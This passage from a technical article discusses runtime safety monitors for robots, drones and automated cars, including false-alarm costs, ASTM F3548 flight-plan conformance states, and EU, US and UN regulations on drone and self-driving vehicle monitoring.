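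When several exceptions apply, the last one takes priority. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot wouldn't call a nurse for someone who was merely unmotivated. The check for physical problems comes only after encouragement. They acknowledge that the robot's ordinary mission software should handle severe physical problems, outside these rules.

A drone rule in the same format might be "if the battery is low, return home, unless another drone blocks the way, in which case hover, unless the battery is nearly empty, in which case land". If the last exception is checked only when the way is blocked, a drone with a nearly empty battery and a clear route will set off for home and may crash on the way. An engineer who adapts this method to drones has to make sure that emergency checks don't depend on a milder exception applying first.

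Rules in this format can also include a deadline and a fallback, such as "slow to 5 m/s within two seconds, otherwise land", which gives the monitor the follow-up check that the incubator monitor lacked.

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a real robot, and report that it kept the robot to its rules with negligible extra running time. This is encouraging for enforcement in general, but a robot that waits a minute between exercises has far more time to spare than a drone closing on another at 20 m/s, so the delay would need to be measured again on a drone.

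### When the response causes the accident

A false alarm from the monitor can cause a collision. If a self-driving car is travelling at 30 m/s on a motorway with an empty road ahead, a false alarm might make it brake at 8 m/s². Another car is following 30 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes just as hard. The cars collide 3.25 seconds after the alarm, with a speed difference of 12 m/s (43 km/h).

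A gentler response can make the same false alarm harmless. If the first car instead slows at 2 m/s² and the driver behind brakes at 3 m/s² after the same 1.5-second reaction time, the gap stays above 23 metres.

False alarms can outnumber true alarms, even with a good monitor. The position check with a 5σ limit raised about one false alarm in 48 hours. If a real violation occurs once in 1,000 hours, the monitor will raise about 21 false alarms for each true one. A vehicle that makes an emergency stop at every alarm would stop unnecessarily about 21 times out of 22.

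The monitor should still act before it is certain. The vehicle can slow gently at the first bad reading while the monitor collects more, and brake hard only if they confirm the danger. The switching condition above determines how long the monitor can wait. A mild response leaves the stronger one available while the vehicle remains recoverable, but once the vehicle is about to leave the recoverable states, waiting for another reading is riskier than braking hard without it.

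Stopping is usually less dangerous for a drone than for a car, because drones rarely follow each other closely. Landing is riskier than hovering, because the drone may be over a river or a playground. Landing is also hard to undo, whereas a drone that hovers after a false alarm can resume its flight a few seconds later, using only some battery.

### Flight plans as declared behaviour

The working practice closest to checking a drone against its declared twin is conformance monitoring in drone traffic management. The operator declares where the drone will be and when, and a service compares its position with that plan. ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), known as F3548, specifies how the companies that provide such services exchange plans and warnings. ("UAS" stands for uncrewed aircraft system.)

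A plan, which the standard calls an operational intent, consists of one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. A delivery flight might have a chain of overlapping blocks along its route, while a drone that inspects a bridge might have one block for the whole job. Two plans conflict if their blocks share at least one point in space and their times overlap. The operator's service supplier checks for conflicts before the flight, and the plan then moves through these states:

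| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| New plan | Accepted | The supplier has coordinated the plan with other suppliers and found no forbidden conflict |
| Accepted | Activated | The operator signals the start, or the drone moves |
| Accepted | Nonconforming | The operator tries to start early, late or outside the planned airspace |
| Activated | Nonconforming | The drone leaves the planned airspace, or its position reports stop for longer than a set time |
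| Nonconforming | Activated | The drone is back inside a coordinated plan |
| Nonconforming | Contingent | The drone hasn't recovered before a time-out |
| Accepted, Activated or Nonconforming | Contingent | The operator declares that the drone can't keep to the plan |
| Contingent | Ended | The operation is over |

A supplier can also move a flight to Contingent if equipment data show that the operator has lost control. An accepted plan that nobody uses, or an activated flight that finishes normally, goes straight to Ended. The table includes two time limits, one for missing position reports and one for recovery, but the standard's overview doesn't give either in seconds. Automated tests from InterUSS, an open-source project for drone traffic software, also check that nobody can create a plan directly as Nonconforming or Contingent.

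Suppose a gust pushes a drone 20 metres outside its planned airspace. Its supplier changes the flight's state to Nonconforming and adds a block of airspace that covers where the drone may go before it recovers. Suppliers with flights nearby get a notification and can ask for the drone's current position. Their operators then decide whether to change course. Once the drone is back in its planned airspace, its supplier removes the extra block and the state returns to Activated.

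If the drone can't recover, the supplier replaces all the planned blocks with new ones for the places the drone might reach. When the operator has lost control completely, the new blocks may have to cover the drone's whole remaining range. A Contingent flight can't return to Activated, even if the fault disappears.

A drone that stays exactly on its route can still become Nonconforming if its radio link fails, and then Contingent when the time-out passes, which can end its flight plan. Treating missing data as a violation is sensible, because the supplier can't tell whether the drone is still on course. The response is also fairly mild, since others get a warning and nobody takes control of the drone.

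### How large should the plan be?

A very large block of airspace has the same weakness as a permissive twin. ASTM says the blocks should be no larger than the target level of safety requires. It suggests sizing them from the drone's total system error, which combines errors in the defined path, in following that path, and in the drone's estimate of its position.

For illustration, suppose the path is exact, the drone follows it with a standard deviation of 3 metres, and its position estimate has a standard deviation of 4 metres. If the two errors are independent and Gaussian, the total is

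√(3² + 4²) = 5 metres

A block that extends 9.8 metres to each side of the route will then contain the drone 95% of the time, and one that extends 16.5 metres will contain it 99.9% of the time. The narrower block leaves more room for other flights but produces far more nonconformance. Operators with more accurate drones can declare smaller blocks, which gives them a reason to invest in accuracy.

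Some incentives favor declaring more airspace than a flight needs. If two plans with equal priority may not overlap, the first one submitted takes precedence, so an operator who plans early can declare a large block and leave others to fly around it. The 2021 standard has no requirements for fair access to airspace, but it has suppliers log data that could inform later requirements.

Suppliers can also monitor an operator's conformance over many flights. If a drone keeps leaving its blocks, the blocks may be too small, or the operator may have overestimated the drone's performance. This monitoring is similar to testing a declared success rate and also requires many observations.

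### What a flight plan leaves out

The five states describe the status of the plan rather than the drone's behaviour, although their guards and clocks make them resemble a small drone twin. A plan stays Activated as long as the drone reports a position inside the right block at the right time, even if the drone accelerates towards another drone, ignores a command or flies with its parachute disabled. This is because the check compares position and time with a declaration, rather than comparing sequences of actions with a model of one particular vehicle.

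A plan is easier to use than a twin because only the supplier that creates it needs to understand the drone's performance. The size of the plan's blocks accounts for that performance, so other suppliers don't need to know how hard the drone can brake. They can request its live position only while it is Nonconforming or Contingent. This avoids much of the disclosure that a detailed twin would require.

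The comparison is less independent than in Iqbal and Buhnova's protocol, where the other drone does the checking. Under F3548, the position data come from the drone itself, and its own operator's supplier compares them with the plan. An authority can also approve an operator's own method of detecting nonconformance, which helps when a drone is inside a tunnel without a radio link. But if the drone reports a false position that lies inside its block, the comparison will not detect the error.

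The standard also doesn't cover collision avoidance in the last few seconds, conflicts with most crewed aircraft, or drones that don't take part. Within those limits, its safety analysis estimates that coordinating plans before flight makes midair collisions roughly 100 to 1,000 times less likely. This estimate is based on stated assumptions, not collision counts, and depends heavily on how many drones take part and how often they leave their plans. Most of the benefit should come from the planning, while monitoring checks whether drones keep to their plans.

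### What drone rules require

The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2021/664 has applied since January 2023 in U-space, airspace that a member state sets aside for drones using digital traffic services. A member state can require conformance monitoring there after assessing the risks of the airspace, but it isn't one of the four services that are always mandatory. The monitoring service must alert an operator whose drone exceeds the deviation limits in its flight authorisation, then alert nearby drone operators, other service providers and the relevant air traffic controllers. The regulation doesn't require the service to take control of the drone.

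In the United States, comparable rules are still only proposed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a draft rule, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their pilots' sight on 7 August 2025. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December 2026 that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July and that the legal deadline was 7 December. The draft also proposes Part 146, for automated data service providers, companies that would, for example, coordinate flight plans and monitor conformance.

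One disputed part of the draft would make some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position give way to drones. The FAA reopened comments on this in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, later found gaps in the FAA's plans for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. Conformance monitoring alone wouldn't close those gaps, because a crewed aircraft may have no plan in the system.

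American operators can use such services without waiting for Part 108. The FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template* is part of an existing approval process that requires a supplier offering conflict detection and conformance monitoring to submit a report from an accepted set of tests.

### What road rules require

Rules for self-driving cars put more weight on what manufacturers learn after vehicles go into service. A UN forum approved global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, continuously monitor their vehicles' performance, and report the results. Each vehicle must also store safety-relevant data.

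There are two sets of rules because countries approve cars in different ways. One is a global technical regulation, which each participating country has to bring into its own law. The other is a draft UN Regulation, No. 185, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, No. 185 will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. The earliest it can enter into force is therefore late January 2027, so the UN News estimate of about a month can't be right for No. 185.

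*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains the monitoring duty based on the draft technical regulation. Manufacturers need processes for monitoring vehicles in use, investigating safety-relevant events, reporting them to authorities and updating their hazard analysis. The stored data must be retrievable in standard formats. After a crash, an investigator could use this data as a trace and check it against a rule, but the duty to monitor and report is different from a check that makes the car brake before a crash.

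The regulation sets general goals, such as that the automated system must not cause a collision, and gives few numbers to build a monitor from. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises the text and reproduces a report from the negotiations in which Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, a documented safety argument and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Status of GID for post-deployment provisions, including ISMR*, draft guidance adds report templates and safety performance indicators, and is meant to include measures for cars that drive outside the conditions they were designed for.

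The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles already require a safety management system and evidence that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), China is preparing mandatory standards that add more detailed technical requirements to the UN text.

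The UN rules don't automatically change American law. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, asked for comments on the draft in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), but Sidley thinks the US almost certainly won't copy the text into its own regulations. NHTSA's existing approach relies on manufacturers to report incidents involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. In 2026, the agency sought approval to reinstate that reporting for three years, with fewer requirements and more focus on safety-critical information.

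None of these drone or road rules requires a digital twin of each vehicle, as a finite-state machine or in any other form. The UN technical regulation doesn't prescribe a particular technology, but it requires manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, from ERTICO, a European partnership on intelligent transport, describes this as an opportunity for companies that build digital twins. A manufacturer could use a twin as part of its evidence, but would first have to show that the twin matches the car well enough for the test in question.
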